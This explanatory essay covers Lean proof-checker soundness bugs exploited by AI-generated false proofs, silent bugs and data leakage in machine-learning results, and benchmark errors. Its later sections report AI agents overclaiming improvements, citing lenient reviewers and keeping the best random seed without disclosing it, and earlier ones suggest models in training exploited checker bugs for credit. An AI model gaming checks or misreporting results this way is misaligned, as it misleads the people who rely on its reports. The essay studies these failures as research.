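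Lean's kernel had failed to check the types of certain arguments in the definition of a nested inductive type. Nanoda did check them, but it accepted the Collatz file because of an unrelated bug, a missing comparison of type names elsewhere in its code. Jeremy Chen had reported that bug, and a fix had come out a week before the report on Lean's kernel, but the copy of nanoda that accepted the file predated the fix.

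So the false proof needed two mistakes in two programs, and it appeared just as one of the mistakes was being fixed. Kumar thinks the timing was a coincidence, though he can't rule out that the AI model had seen the nanoda report. Breitner suggested another explanation, that AI models had recently become good enough to find the Lean bug.

The bug also got past comparator. The reader writes the theorem statement in a trusted file, and comparator builds the submitted proof in an isolated environment, exports it in a simple format, replays it through the kernel and confirms that it proves the reader's statement. This guards against many tricks, but replaying the proof through a faulty kernel gives the same wrong answer.

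A mathematician writing Lean in the usual way could not have hit this bug by accident. Lean's front end, which translates what people type into the core language, checks the arguments that the kernel did not check and would have reported an error. To reach the bug, someone had to write a program that sent the definition straight to the kernel. An AI system that tries anything that might get a proof accepted could conceivably do this without being asked.

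### What the other kernels caught

Three days before Kumar published his file, Lean's developers released a fix for a different kernel bug, one that did not get past comparator. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1 (2026-07-22)* credits Patrick Hulin, who found the bug with help from GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model.

After the Collatz case, the developers went through the kernel more thoroughly. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.0 (2026-08-10)* lists twelve changes, several of which only add checks as a precaution. It describes five as fixing soundness problems, including the two from July. Two of those five problems could get past comparator unless the user also ran an external checker such as nanoda.

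More bugs followed within two weeks. Daniel Selsam of OpenAI, who had used the company's internal models, reported that the kernel's test for whether two expressions were equal could give different results depending on which comparisons it had made earlier. An OpenAI agent then turned the bug into two proofs of False. Nanoda rejected both, but it accepted a false proof based on another bug, in the test for whether a term is a proposition. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.1 (2026-08-21)* describes both bugs, along with faults in the software around the kernel.

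| Fault, and the release with the fix | Official kernel | Nanoda | Lean4lean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchecked arguments in nested types (4.32.2) | Accepted False | Current version unaffected, but an older one had a separate bug | Affected |
| Equality answers that depended on earlier ones (4.33.1) | Accepted False | Rejected both known proofs | Not stated |
| Wrong test for propositions (4.33.1) | Accepted False | Also accepted it | Believed unaffected |
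| Overflow in Lean's memory management (4.33.1) | Could accept False | Unaffected | Runs on the same software |

This record supports de Moura's defence fairly well. For each of the four faults, at least one other kernel would catch it, or the developers believe one would, provided the user had the current version. But the kernels are not completely independent. Carneiro modelled lean4lean closely on the official kernel, and it shared the Collatz bug because its code for inductive types is a port of the original.

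An independent kernel also helps only the people who run it. Most Lean users rely on the blue ticks in their editor, and the Lean Language Reference originally described even comparator as using only the official kernel. After the Collatz case, Lean's developers promised to invest in more independent checkers and advised anyone worried about malicious proofs to keep nanoda up to date as well.

One of the August faults could in principle have led Lean's kernel to accept a false proof from someone who wasn't trying to trick it. Lean uses an outside library, GMP, for arithmetic with very large numbers, and older versions of GMP can give wrong results in rare cases. Lean's portable Linux releases had been using one of those versions. A kernel that does not use GMP would catch the error.

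Proving a kernel correct would remove more of the doubt than writing another one. Carneiro has verified the main body of lean4lean's type checker. He lists inductive types among the parts still to be verified, along with projections, which extract a component from a data structure. The Collatz file exploited a fault in each of these two areas, one in Lean's kernel and the other in nanoda.

### From a false proof to a repair

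Gopinathan did not need to know anything about the Collatz conjecture, because he could remove the mathematics until he was left with only the part that the kernel wrongly accepted. Brossard packaged his proof of 0 = 1 so that anyone could run it with two commands and get the same result every time. He and the developers therefore did not have to argue about whether there was a bug.

A small example like this is still useful after the fix. Lean's developers added a test for the proposition bug, based on a proof generated by OpenAI's models. They also run a public "arena" that tries small test cases on many kernels. On Lean's results page *Checker "kiota"*, individual cases take a few milliseconds or less, so anyone who writes a new kernel can find out almost immediately whether it repeats certain old mistakes.

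The repair can be small because the fault is in one program. In the Collatz case, the developers added a missing type check and did not change Lean's logic. A small repair can still be incomplete. When the developers fixed the test for propositions, they had to make the same correction in another kernel file, which had its own copy of the faulty code.

After a kernel bug is fixed, somebody has to find out which old proofs depended on it. Lean stores its proofs in full, so a corrected kernel can check them again without help from the people who wrote them. Lean4checker reads the stored files and replays them through the kernel, and Lean4lean can do the same with different code. Brossard advised organisations that use Lean for security-critical work to recheck their existing proofs with the repaired version. Some standards for security products and aircraft software accept formal proofs as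 evidence, and he argued that nobody should rely on such evidence from an affected kernel until they have rechecked it.

Lean's release notes for July and August don't mention any library theorem that failed after the repairs, but they don't report a complete recheck with a clean result either, so they leave open whether any library proof was lost. There are still good reasons to expect few or no losses. Library authors normally write their theorems through the front end, which would have rejected the definition behind the Collatz file. Mathlib's maintainers also regularly move it to new versions of Lean, which requires rebuilding it. If a Mathlib proof relied on a bug, the repaired kernel should reject it and the build would fail.

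Rechecking can also miss problems. After a DeepSeek model found a bug in Lean in May 2025, Rute (2025), in *What are all the checks in Mathlib*, asked what would happen if a theorem were never saved to the stored files. If other theorems used it, they would fail and somebody would notice. Rute suspected that lean4checker could silently skip a missing theorem that no others used, since the tool can only replay what is in the files.

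Even so, rechecking a library of proofs takes mostly computer time. A researcher who finds a bug in a machine-learning pipeline has to rerun the affected part of the experiment, which may mean training the model from scratch, because the published score can't be rechecked on its own.

### Bugs that nobody noticed

All of this begins only once somebody has found the bug. The first stable release of Lean 4 came out in September 2023, so the Collatz bug was there for almost three years. People ran an enormous number of proofs through the kernel in that time and saw nothing wrong. They were unlikely to, because ordinary proofs never reached the faulty code. Years of successful use show that a kernel works on the proofs people normally write, but they show much less about what it would do with an unusual one.

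Bugs can go unnoticed for just as long in parts of Lean outside the kernel. In September 2026, the security company Trail of Bits published a few lines of Lean that appeared to prove Fermat's last theorem and displayed blue ticks. Its *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) explains that the cause was a fault in a function for cutting up strings, which affected every stable version of Lean up to 4.33.1. The company found the fault while using GPT-5.6 to try out a new code review method.

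The way the Collatz bug came to light is also less reassuring than its quick repair, because Kumar picked a claim that nobody would take on trust. *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes the stunt as a cheeky part of launching his company, which uses a formally verified proof checker. According to the post, anyone who reviewed the file, including the AI model Claude, could tell that it was a cheat.

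An extraordinary claim can arouse suspicion before anyone has checked the proof. When Sweeney (2025), in *Alleged Collatz Conjecture proof*, asked Lean users about an earlier claim to have settled the Collatz conjecture, someone replied within five minutes that a proof of only 140 lines "feels impossible to me". A false lemma about an obscure inequality in the middle of a long project would not get that reaction, and people would probably just use it.

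This is a serious objection to treating the Collatz case as typical. It applies less to the other cases, because people can search for kernel bugs without waiting for a suspicious theorem. Carneiro started from the kernel's code and a proof he could not finish. Stérin's search was for proofs of False, so it did not require anyone to judge which theorems are plausible.

AI models have made it much easier to search for bugs in proof assistants, and easier to produce false proofs. De Moura said of the Collatz case, "This is going to keep happening." People may not have been looking for all of the bugs they found. The LessWrong post raises the possibility that OpenAI found some of the bugs it reported because a model in training had used them to get credit for false proofs.

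Max and Thomas, who wrote the post, have bet $256 on whether a more convincing false proof will appear within a year. For Max to win, an AI-generated proof has to pass comparator and then survive at least 48 hours of attention from at least two experienced Lean programmers. The flaw can be a bug in Lean or a statement that subtly differs from the intended one. Max expects this to happen because companies train models by rewarding them for accepted proofs, which tends to produce models that cheat.

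Thomas, who writes Lean tools for a living, expects more kernel bugs too, but he doubts that a false proof can look normal however it is inspected. For example, if someone writes out the bad definition from the Collatz file as ordinary Lean code, the front end reports an error. Reviewers could run that test automatically on every definition in a project. He is more worried about a small trick inside an enormous proof, since AI models can produce 100 million lines of code that no person will read.

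## What bugs do to machine-learning results

The kernel bugs in Lean and Rocq led to proofs of False, which anybody could recognise as wrong, but a bug in a machine-learning pipeline can produce a score that looks normal or even excellent. *The Elements of Statistical Learning*, a standard textbook by Hastie, Tibshirani and Friedman, demonstrates this with a simulation on data that contain nothing to learn.

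### An excellent score on pure noise

Suppose a researcher simulates 50 patients, half of them sick, with 5,000 measurements from each. Every measurement is a random number unrelated to who is sick. No classifier can do better than guessing, so the true error rate is 50 percent.

The researcher doesn't know that. Since 5,000 measurements are a lot for 50 patients, they keep the 100 that correlate most strongly with the labels. They then train a nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives each new patient the label of the most similar patient in the training data.

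With so few patients, a separate test set would be tiny, so the researcher uses five-fold cross-validation. They divide the patients into five groups of ten, train on four groups and test on the fifth, and repeat until each group has been the test set once. The reported error is the average over the five rounds.

devmacrile's *Sloppy implementation of a simulation exemplifying a common error in performing cross-validation* quotes a textbook passage in which the average cross-validation error rate over 50 simulations was 3 percent, when it should have been about 50 percent. Below the quotation is code for repeating the exercise.

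The researcher mistakenly used all 50 labels to choose the measurements before starting the cross-validation. The cross-validation itself looks correct because no patient was in the training and test groups at the same time.

Chance gives each random measurement some correlation with the labels. With 50 patients, that correlation has a standard deviation of about 1/√49, or 0.14. The 100 measurements with the highest correlations are the top 2 percent of the 5,000, which begins about two standard deviations above zero, at a correlation of roughly 0.29. On a typical measurement in this group, the averages for sick and healthy patients differ by about 0.7 standard deviations. A single measurement with that difference wouldn't separate the patients well, but the classifier combines 100 of them.

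These gaps exist only among the 50 patients whose labels the researcher used, and those 50 include the test patients. Hastie and his co-authors picked ten of these patients at random and calculated the correlation between each chosen measurement and the ten patients' labels. The correlations averaged about 0.28, whereas for ten new patients they would have averaged about zero.

In Python's scikit-learn library, the researcher can correct the mistake by changing one line. Here `X` contains the measurements and `y` the labels:

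```
select, classify = SelectKBest(k=100), KNeighborsClassifier(1)

# Wrong: chooses the measurements once, using all 50 labels
error = 1 - cross_val_score(classify, select.fit_transform(X, y), y, cv=5).mean()

# Right: chooses them again in each round, using only the 40 training patients
error = 1 - cross_val_score(make_pipeline(select, classify), X, y, cv=5).mean()
```

The function `make_pipeline` joins the two steps, so the library repeats both in every round. The chosen measurements then give no information about the ten test patients, and the measured error goes back to about 50 percent. The guide *data leakage* recommends the same function and notes that a reader can find this sort of mixing in the code, but can find some other leaks only in the data.

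Both versions run without a warning.

When devmacrile ran the simulation, the average error came out at 8.7 percent instead of 3. The code ends with the comment "Not sure if this is an error on my part or not." It probably was, because one line trains the classifier on the group of ten patients that it should have kept for testing, and the program then tests on the other 40. Changing `==` to `!=` in that line would fix this. So a demonstration of one silent bug very likely contained another, and devmacrile suspected it only because the textbook had published a figure to compare with. The extra bug did not affect the conclusion, since 8.7 percent is also far from 50.

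### The same mistake with real patients

Genetic studies often have thousands of measurements on a few dozen people. In 2002, Ambroise and McLachlan reexamined analyses with fewer than 100 samples and between 2,000 and 7,000 predictors. According to *Overfitting to Predictors and External Validation*, the original method of cross-validation gave error rates very close to zero. The error was 15 to 20 percentage points higher on samples that had not been used to choose the predictors or train the model.

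They also shuffled the labels in the dataset with the most predictors per sample, and the original method could still give zero error. Running this test before publication would have exposed the mistake.

The mistake can also determine which method looks better in a comparison. In a 2002 *Nature* study, van 't Veer and colleagues used gene activity to predict how 78 breast cancer patients would fare. They chose 70 genes out of 4,918 by how well each correlated with the outcomes of all 78 patients. The course slides *Cross-validation and the Bootstrap* compare the resulting gene score with six ordinary clinical measures, such as age and tumour size, on the same patients.

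The comparison uses each predictor's z-score, which is its estimated effect divided by the uncertainty of that estimate. The gene score had a z-score of 3.75, far higher than the 2.03 for tumour size, the best clinical measure.

The slides then repeat the comparison with a fairer gene score. The patients are divided into 13 groups of six, and each group is scored with a prediction rule whose genes were chosen, and which was built, using only the other 72 patients. The gene score's z-score falls to 2.30, about level with the 2.33 for a clinical measure of whether the tumour has grown into blood vessels. The genes still carried some information, but they no longer stood out. According to the slides, many high-profile genomics papers make the same mistake.

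### Planting bugs in working code

These examples show that a bug can produce a believable number, but not how often that happens. Leotta, Olianas and colleagues (2019), in *How Do Implementation Bugs Affect the Results of Machine Learning Algorithms?*, investigated this by planting bugs in working code.

Leotta and colleagues took scikit-learn's code for two classifiers, a small neural network and logistic regression. They used an automatic tool to make faulty copies, each with a single changed line. The tool might replace a plus with a minus or make an "if" condition always true. It made 576 faulty copies of the neural network and 732 of logistic regression. The researchers ran every copy on nine datasets, six artificial and three real, and compared its accuracy with that of the original code.

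| Outcome of a run | Neural network | Logistic regression |
|---|---|---|
| The program never reached the changed line | 39% | 51% |
| The program ran the line and the accuracy stayed the same | 25% | 25% |
| The program crashed, reported an error or never finished | 27% | 18% |
| The program finished with a different accuracy | 9% | 5% |

Leotta and colleagues call a bug silent if it leaves the results unchanged, and about two-thirds of their bugs were silent. A bug that changes the accuracy without stopping the program gives readers of a paper more reason to worry, but this happened in only 9 and 5 percent of runs.

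At first, this looks like evidence against the claim that buggy pipelines often give plausible numbers. When a planted bug had any effect, it stopped the program about three times out of four. When the program finished with a different accuracy, the number was often suspicious. Accuracy fell by more than a third in about 42 percent of those cases, fell by less in 44 percent, and rose in the remaining 14 percent.

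A programmer whose code crashes will fix it before writing a paper, so the bugs left at publication are mostly ones that let the program finish. Even if each of these bugs is unlikely to change the result, the chance that at least one does grows with the number of bugs. Reiter cites a rule of thumb that commercial software has at least one bug per 100 lines, and he expects research code to have more. At one bug per 100 lines, a pipeline of 1,000 lines has ten bugs. When the planted bugs let the program finish, accuracy changed in 12 percent of the neural-network runs and 6 percent of the logistic-regression runs. If ten independent bugs change the result at those rates, the chance that at least one does is between 1 − 0.94¹⁰ and 1 − 0.88¹⁰, or very roughly between 45 and 75 percent.

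This estimate deserves limited confidence, because people's mistakes differ from random changes to single lines. Leotta and colleagues acknowledge that their tool could not represent every kind of bug. It also changed only the classifiers' code, not the code that loaded the data, split them or calculated the score. The study therefore had little chance of producing leakage, which produced the 3 percent in the noise example.

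In 13 of the 1,308 faulty copies, the planted bug lowered accuracy by at least 20 points on exactly one dataset and by no more than five on any other. One of these bugs turned a minus into a plus in logistic regression. It made no difference to accuracy on three datasets, lowered it by at most 1.3 points on four, and raised it slightly on one used to predict heart disease. On the remaining dataset, used to sort people into eight classes by body mass, accuracy fell by 38 points.

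The automatic tests that scikit-learn's developers use to catch mistakes in new versions missed this bug. In all, 279 of the faulty copies passed those tests, although many of their bugs may have been harmless. Nearly half of the changed lines never ran on any of the nine datasets, so their effect on other data is unknown. The Collatz bug survived in Lean for a similar reason.

Nobody knows in advance what accuracy a correct classifier should get, so testers can change the input in a way that should have a predictable effect and check for that effect. In this technique, called metamorphic testing, a tester might reorder the columns of measurements, which should not change a nearest-neighbour classifier's predictions. Leotta and colleagues consider metamorphic testing one of the best methods available, but no practical set of such tests covers everything a program should do. They add that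 people in machine learning often rely on cross-validation to check their code, although it was never designed for that.

### Leakage in published papers

Somebody has to check published papers to find out how many mistakes get into print, since planted bugs can't show this. In a 2022 survey, Kapoor and Narayanan counted 329 papers with leakage in 17 fields. In a later post, *Scientists should use AI as a tool, not an oracle*, they put the total at about 650 papers in 30 fields.

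The total depends on how many fields somebody has examined, so the increase doesn't mean that leakage became twice as common. Most of the 30 fields are medical, and Kapoor and Narayanan suspect that medical researchers check past work more carefully. They believe the true number of affected papers is far higher, since systematic searches in many fields have found leakage in most of the papers sampled. But nobody has randomly sampled papers from all of the science that uses machine learning, so the 650 papers can't be turned into an error rate.

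Mistakes also seem common even in papers nobody had singled out for leakage. Reiter's ReproHum project repeated experiments from five papers on language technology and found bugs, misreported numbers or similar problems in all five. Five papers are too few to estimate a percentage, but this result would be surprising if such problems were rare.

An error of this kind can stand for years because nobody in the usual publication process is responsible for finding it. Peer reviewers don't normally check code, and outsiders who want to check often can't get the data. Kapoor and Narayanan cite an examination of 1,800 papers published with a promise to share data on request. For 93 percent of them, the data was not shared.

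Finding the error may not help much either. After a paper fails to replicate, only 3 percent of the articles that cite it also cite the failed replication. Lean users could get rid of the Collatz bug by updating, but readers of a flawed paper have no equivalent fix. Kapoor and Narayanan say that journals almost never retract such papers.

Spectacular claims, like the Collatz "disproof", attract more attention than modest ones. In December 2023, two papers in *Nature* reported that AI had helped discover more than 2.2 million new materials and that a robotic laboratory had made 41 of them. Critics soon found that most of the 41 were misidentified and the rest were already known, and that a sample of 250 compounds from the larger collection was mostly junk. A paper that reports a two-point improvement in reading chest scans is unlikely to get such scrutiny.

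### Errors in shared benchmarks

A benchmark is a shared set of test problems with a fixed way of scoring the answers. Using one removes many chances for individual researchers to make mistakes, but an error in the benchmark affects the results of everyone who uses it.

Reiter notes that about 10 percent of MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions widely used to evaluate language models, was wrong. The benchmark came out in 2020, and the analysis he cites appeared in 2024. If the listed answer is wrong for 10 percent of the questions, a model that always answers correctly will score 90 percent. A score of 95 percent would then be a sign that the model had learned some of the wrong answers.

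Programming benchmarks can have the same problem, even though they run the model's code instead of comparing it with a listed answer. In August 2024, OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real programming tasks that people had screened for quality. In February 2026, it published an audit of 138 tasks that models often failed. The Decoder reports in *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on* that at least 59.4 percent of these had flawed tests that rejected correct solutions. That is about 82 tasks, or 16 percent of the benchmark, and the flaws had been there for a year and a half.

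OpenAI found these flaws by auditing tasks that models had failed. Such an audit would tend to miss tests that wrongly accept bad code, because models are more likely to pass tasks with those tests.

Mathematics benchmarks can contain errors too. Epoch AI, a research organisation, launched its FrontierMath benchmark in November 2024 with difficult problems whose answers a program can mark. In June 2026 it published a corrected version, *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, as part of an update that addressed errors in 42 percent of all FrontierMath problems. Some of those errors may have gone uncorrected for 19 months. The marking program only checks whether a model's answer matches the expected one, so it cannot detect mistakes in the problem or the expected answer.

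These are among the most closely watched benchmarks in the field, and their owners had the money and the motive to correct them. A colleague of Reiter's recently found that a respected dataset from 2017 had many wrong labels of the kind he was studying. He asked Reiter how to tell other users, and Reiter couldn't think of a reliable way.

### Which way a bug pushes the result

Most machine-learning papers claim that one method beats another, so the effect of a bug depends on which method's score it changes. Let b be the number of points that bugs add to a score, with a negative b for bugs that lower it. Then:

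measured lead = true lead + b(new method) − b(baseline)

A bug can hide a real improvement by lowering the new method's score, while one that raises the score can create a false improvement or exaggerate a real one. A bug that lowers the baseline's score inflates the new method's lead just as much, even though the new method's own code and score are correct.

| Fault in the chest-scan experiment | New method's score | Baseline's score | Measured lead |
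|---|---|---|---|
| The new method's loading code turns some scans black | Too low | Correct | Too small |
| The new method chooses image features using the test labels | Too high | Correct | Too large |
| The researcher hardly tunes the baseline | Correct | Too low | Too large |
| A tenth of the test labels are wrong at random | Too low | Too low | Too small, if the new method is better |

Wrong test labels affect both methods, but the effects don't fully cancel. If 10 percent of the labels are flipped at random, a true lead of five points shrinks to four on average, because the better method loses credit for more correct answers.

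A data leak may bias a comparison between two methods even when it affects both. If the same patients are in the training and test data, a large neural network may be able to memorise them while a simple method cannot. The network will then gain more from the leak and seem better at detecting disease.

Weak baselines are hard to notice because the faulty result is for the method nobody is excited about. Lipton and Steinhardt describe a 2016 study of a benchmark meant to test how well programs understand news articles. Chen, Bolton and Manning, who conducted the study, found that a program could answer 73 percent of the questions from a single sentence, and that only 2 percent required several. Simpler neural networks and linear classifiers then beat the earlier, more complicated designs. Those designs had looked necessary, even if their code had no bugs, because researchers had not tested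 the simple methods properly.

Lipton and Steinhardt also complain that researchers often propose several changes at once without testing which of them matters. The usual test, an ablation study, removes one change at a time and measures the effect. Without it, a new method can get the credit for a bug fix, as when its programmer happens to repair an old fault in the data loading.

A bug that inflates one paper's result can also make later, sound work look worse. Suppose a paper reports 92 percent because of a leak, when the method achieves 85. Other researchers will take 92 as the baseline, and a method that reaches 88 without a leak will look like a failure. Frustrated researchers have told Kapoor and Narayanan that they find it impossible to publish good work in some areas because their models don't beat a "state of the art" that rests on uncorrected errors.

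### Whether a good score is evidence of sound code

Most bugs make a program worse at its job. Among runs with planted bugs that finished with a different accuracy, 86 percent had a lower one. A learning algorithm is easier to break than to improve by accident. One might therefore argue that if a model does well, its code is probably sound.

The argument works well when any bug would have to be in the learning code and somebody else controls the test. In some competitions, the organisers keep the test labels secret and score every entry with the same program. The code behind a model that scores 87 percent there may still have bugs, but the model really does predict those labels. That may be all that matters to someone who just wants a working classifier for similar data.

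The test works much less well when the researcher also wrote the code that splits the data and calculates the score, because a bug in that code can give a useless classifier a high score. In the noise example, an error rate of 3 percent was very strong evidence of a bug, because the true rate was 50 percent. Knowledge of the subject can also help researchers recognize an implausible result. Kapoor and Narayanan say that the scores in the civil-war papers, well over 90 percent on a scale where guessing gets 50, should have sounded impossible from the start.

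A good score is also weak evidence that a small lead is real. A bug can lower a program's score from 90 percent to 87, which still looks respectable. If that program is the baseline, a new method may appear to beat it only because of the bug, and the baseline's score will give readers little reason to suspect a problem.

Even if raising bugs are rare, they can be common among published successes. Suppose researchers try 1,000 new methods, of which 100 are really better than the baseline. Suppose also that 30 percent of the experiments have a bug that changes the new method's score, and that 14 percent of those bugs raise it, as in the runs with planted bugs. To keep the sum simple, assume that every raising bug produces a win, every lowering bug produces a loss, and chance plays no part:

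| | Better methods | Other methods |
|---|---|---|
| Experiments | 100 | 900 |
| Wins from sound experiments | 70 | 0 |
| Wins from experiments with a raising bug | 4 | 38 |
| Losses | 26 | 862 |

About a third of the 112 wins (38) are false. Six out of seven bugs lowered the score, but every bug among the wins raised the score. If journals mostly publish wins, readers will see hardly any of the bugs that made a method look worse.

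The 30 percent figure is invented, and the real proportion could be much lower because many bugs that raise a score would be too small to produce a win. Bugs in the baseline would push the proportion up, because bugs usually lower a score, and a lower baseline score helps the new method. The calculation also assumes that researchers check wins and losses equally hard, but they tend to look harder for a bug after a loss.

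## Why results that look like success are checked less

Researchers usually recheck their code when a new method loses to the baseline and are more likely to start writing the paper when it wins. This is understandable, since most bugs lower a score, but it leaves in place the bugs that cause false wins.

In a 1974 speech, the physicist Richard Feynman described what happened after Robert Millikan measured the charge of the electron. Millikan's value was slightly low because he used the wrong figure for the viscosity of air. Later physicists' results rose gradually towards the right value over the years instead of reaching it at once. Feynman's explanation was that physicists looked harder for mistakes when their number was far above Millikan's than when it was close to his.

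Feynman's story is only an anecdote, and the later measurements may have drifted for other reasons. A proper test would give many people work containing the same mistake and vary only the result it produces.

### The same error with two different results

Ferman and Finamor (2025), in *There must be an error here!*, ran such an experiment on applicants for research jobs at the World Bank. The applicants took a data-analysis test as part of the screening, and 1,036 agreed to share their answers for research.

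The applicants first read the results of six real trials of programmes that match lessons to each pupil's level. All six had raised test scores, by between 0.08 and 0.16 standard deviations. The applicants then guessed the effect of a similar, fictional programme, and more than 87 percent guessed within that range, so nearly all of them expected a positive result.

Each applicant then received data from the fictional trial, which covered 480 schools in two states. They had to estimate the programme's effect on language scores in one state and then in the other. The files used 99 to mark a missing score, and the data dictionary that came with them explained this. An applicant who didn't remove the 99s would treat them as real scores and get the wrong answer.

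Ferman and Finamor built two versions of the files and assigned them at random. The same oversight gave opposite results in the two groups:

| | Estimate for first state | Estimate for second state |
|---|---|---|
| Surprise-first group, 99s left in | −0.16 | +0.15 |
| Expected-first group, 99s left in | +0.15 | −0.16 |
| Either group, 99s removed | About 0 | About 0 |

Applicants could revise their answers at the end, and the recruiters used only the final version, so nobody lost a job because they were assigned the harder order. The researchers used the answers applicants gave before revising.

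The main analysis covers 788 applicants who had already shown that they could run a regression. In the first state, 7.8 percent of the expected-first group caught the error, compared with 8.8 percent of the surprise-first group. Ferman and Finamor had registered this comparison in advance, but the result is inconclusive. The two-sided p-value was 0.61, meaning that if the order made no difference, there would be a 61 percent chance of a gap at least this large in either direction.

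They later noticed a more precise comparison in the same data, among people who missed the error in the first state and caught it in the second. These people made up 0.5 percent of the surprise-first group and about 2 percent of the expected-first group. Those in the surprise-first group had already accepted a negative result, so presumably the contradiction between the two states alerted them. In the expected-first group, either the contradiction or the negative result itself could have done so. If the order of the contradictory results doesn't matter, subtracting the first share from the second gives the share of people who catch the error only when the result is unexpected.

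Ferman and Finamor combined the two comparisons, giving more weight to the more precise one. They estimate that an unexpected result raises the chance of catching the error by 1.4 percentage points, an 18 percent increase over the original 7.8 percent. That is about 11 people out of 788. The two-sided p-value is 0.051. It falls to 0.028 in the one-sided test they had planned to use, and rises to 0.12 if the analysis includes applicants who couldn't run the regression.

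This is weak evidence. Roughly nine-tenths of the weight in the combined estimate comes from a comparison that the researchers acknowledge they thought of after seeing the data. The abstract's phrase "almost 20% more likely" sounds much more solid than the figure of 11 people.

The experiment gives much stronger evidence that people miss errors whatever the result. Over 90 percent of both groups missed the error in the first state. Most of the surprise-first group had just read six trials in which this kind of teaching helped, found that it did significant harm, and entered the number anyway. They were trying to impress an employer, and the files included an explanation of the 99s.

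Skilled applicants were more likely to catch the error, but there is no sign that the result influenced them less. Of all the applicants in the expected-first group, 9.6 percent of those who scored above the median on the opening questions caught the error, compared with 3.9 percent of the rest. The estimated effect of a surprising result was larger for the better scorers, though the difference could easily be due to chance.

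### Expected results and welcome results

The applicants had no stake in the teaching programme, so the experiment only tested whether people check results less when they expect them. Ferman and Finamor call it a natural conjecture that people also check results less when the results are favourable to them.

Researchers often get a result that they both expected and hoped for. In a placebo test, economists repeat their analysis in a setting where there should be no effect. They expect to find nothing, and finding nothing also supports their main result. If a bug hides an effect there, they have little reason to look for the bug.

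A machine-learning researcher who tries an unlikely idea expects it to fail, so a success is both surprising and welcome. The surprise should make them check harder, but the wish to publish may make them check less. The World Bank experiment can't show which would matter more, or how large the effect would be for someone who has spent a year on a method and has a deadline in a few days.

### What AI agents build on

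AI research agents often choose their next experiment from the results of the last one, so a false success can affect everything that follows. *Open-Endedness Bench* (Shi, Ji and colleagues, 2026) uses logs of past agent runs to measure how often this happens.

On two tasks, the logs record the true outcome of individual experiments. In one, agents try to train a small language model faster than the standing record. In the other, they try to improve a chip design that a hidden program grades. Shi and colleagues used a language model to identify what the agents had concluded from each experiment, and compared that with the true outcome. An experiment counted as a real improvement if it beat the best earlier result in the same run.

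| What the agent concluded | Real improvement: training speed | Real improvement: chip design | Later work built on it: training speed | Later work built on it: chip design |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It was an improvement | 16% | 29% | 91% | 52% |
| It was no improvement | 1% | 20% | 20% | 60% |
| Nothing stated | 3% | 31% | 33% | 51% |

On the training-speed task, an experiment the agents called an improvement was far more likely to be one than an experiment they called a failure, but about five in six of the claimed improvements were false. Running the same settings twice changed the result by more than most of the agents' modifications did, so a modification that did nothing could easily look like progress. Of the agents' 324 follow-up experiments, 194 built on a false improvement.

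Any sensible researcher would build on what seems to work, so doing so isn't a bias. The agents' mistake was to treat one noisy run as enough evidence. Repeating the promising runs a few times would probably have exposed many of the false successes. Shi and colleagues measured what the agents built on, not how hard the agents looked for mistakes. Their figures therefore show how false successes spread, but not that agents check apparent successes less.

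The chip-design task doesn't show even that pattern, because the agents built on their supposed successes slightly less often than on their supposed failures. They overclaimed there too, and an experiment they called an improvement was no more likely to be one than an experiment they said nothing about. With only two tasks, 460 experiments and 16 runs, it is hard to say which task is more typical.

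Agents can be good judges of their own work when the score they see reliably predicts the score that counts. *OWE-Bench* (2026) gave agents long engineering tasks with a visible development score and a hidden final one. Picking the attempt with the best development score out of eight raised the hidden score by 6.4 points over a random pick, about half the gain from picking the attempt with the best hidden score. Within a single run, the version an agent chose to submit was on average less than two points below the best it had produced.

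Agents can often tell which of their versions is best, but they seem worse at telling whether that version improves on what they started with, at least when the differences are small and the noise is large.

In one experiment, AI agents seem to have trusted a review because it was favorable. Researchers gave the agents questions from unpublished conference papers and had them write two papers, using several AI tools to review the drafts. According to R&D World's *AI agents with $3,000 budget flunk open-ended AI research assignment*, the tools disagreed, and the agents gave too much weight to the most lenient one, which had recommended accepting early drafts, and cited it in their final reports. Human reviewers rejected both papers, one of which the agent's own reviewer had declined to accept in all ten rounds of revision. Two papers are too small a sample to measure a tendency.

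### Keeping the best run

Reporting the best of several seeds can create a false win without any bug, and the exaggeration grows with the number of runs. Suppose reruns of a method vary with a standard deviation of one point, and the scores follow a bell curve:

| Number of runs | Average excess of the best run over the true mean |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 points |
| 5 | 1.2 points |
| 10 | 1.5 points |
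| 20 | 1.9 points |

If the baseline gets one run and the new method gets ten, the new method will appear 1.5 points better on average, even if the two are equally good.

Choosing the best run separately for each dataset makes this worse. Suppose four datasets have independent noise. A researcher who picks the single run with the best average gains only about 0.8 points, because good luck on one dataset partly cancels bad luck on another. Picking the best run on each dataset gains the full 1.5 points on all four, and the researcher then reports an average that no single run achieved.

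Agents did this in InnovationEval, which tests whether AI can invent machine-learning methods as good as those of human researchers. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026), subtitled "Not yet, but it will claim otherwise", describes how agents tried to match the gains from a training method that humans had recently published and the models had never seen. In that method, a model teaches itself using its earlier mistakes. The agents used thousands of dollars' worth of computing time, and their best efforts reached 15 percent of the human method's gains.

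*Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues, 2026), which is about numbers that agents attach to the wrong experiment, also summarises a case in which agents made many nearly identical training runs and submitted the best result for each dataset. The agents mentioned this selection only in passing or not at all, although their transcripts show they knew about it. Without the selection that fell outside the task's scope, little of the claimed improvement remained.

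Shi and colleagues found similar behavior on another task, in which agents had ten hours to improve a small language model. The GPT models rarely broke the rules there, but in three of the four cases where they did, they reran the same recipe with different random seeds and kept the best-scoring run.

A reader can't detect this unless the paper discloses how many other runs there were.

### The highest scores in 312 runs

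Choosing the run with the top score tends to favor flawed runs. In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) had three AI coding agents, each with two language models, try to improve a program that predicts whether a flight will leave late. Each of the six combinations ran 52 times, for a total of 312 runs.

The agents had 100,000 flights for training and another 100,000 for evaluation, which they could use to measure their progress but not to train. A further million flights, which no agent saw, determined the final score. That score is the chance that the model ranks a late flight above an on-time one, so guessing scores 0.5. The program scored 0.715 before the agents changed anything.

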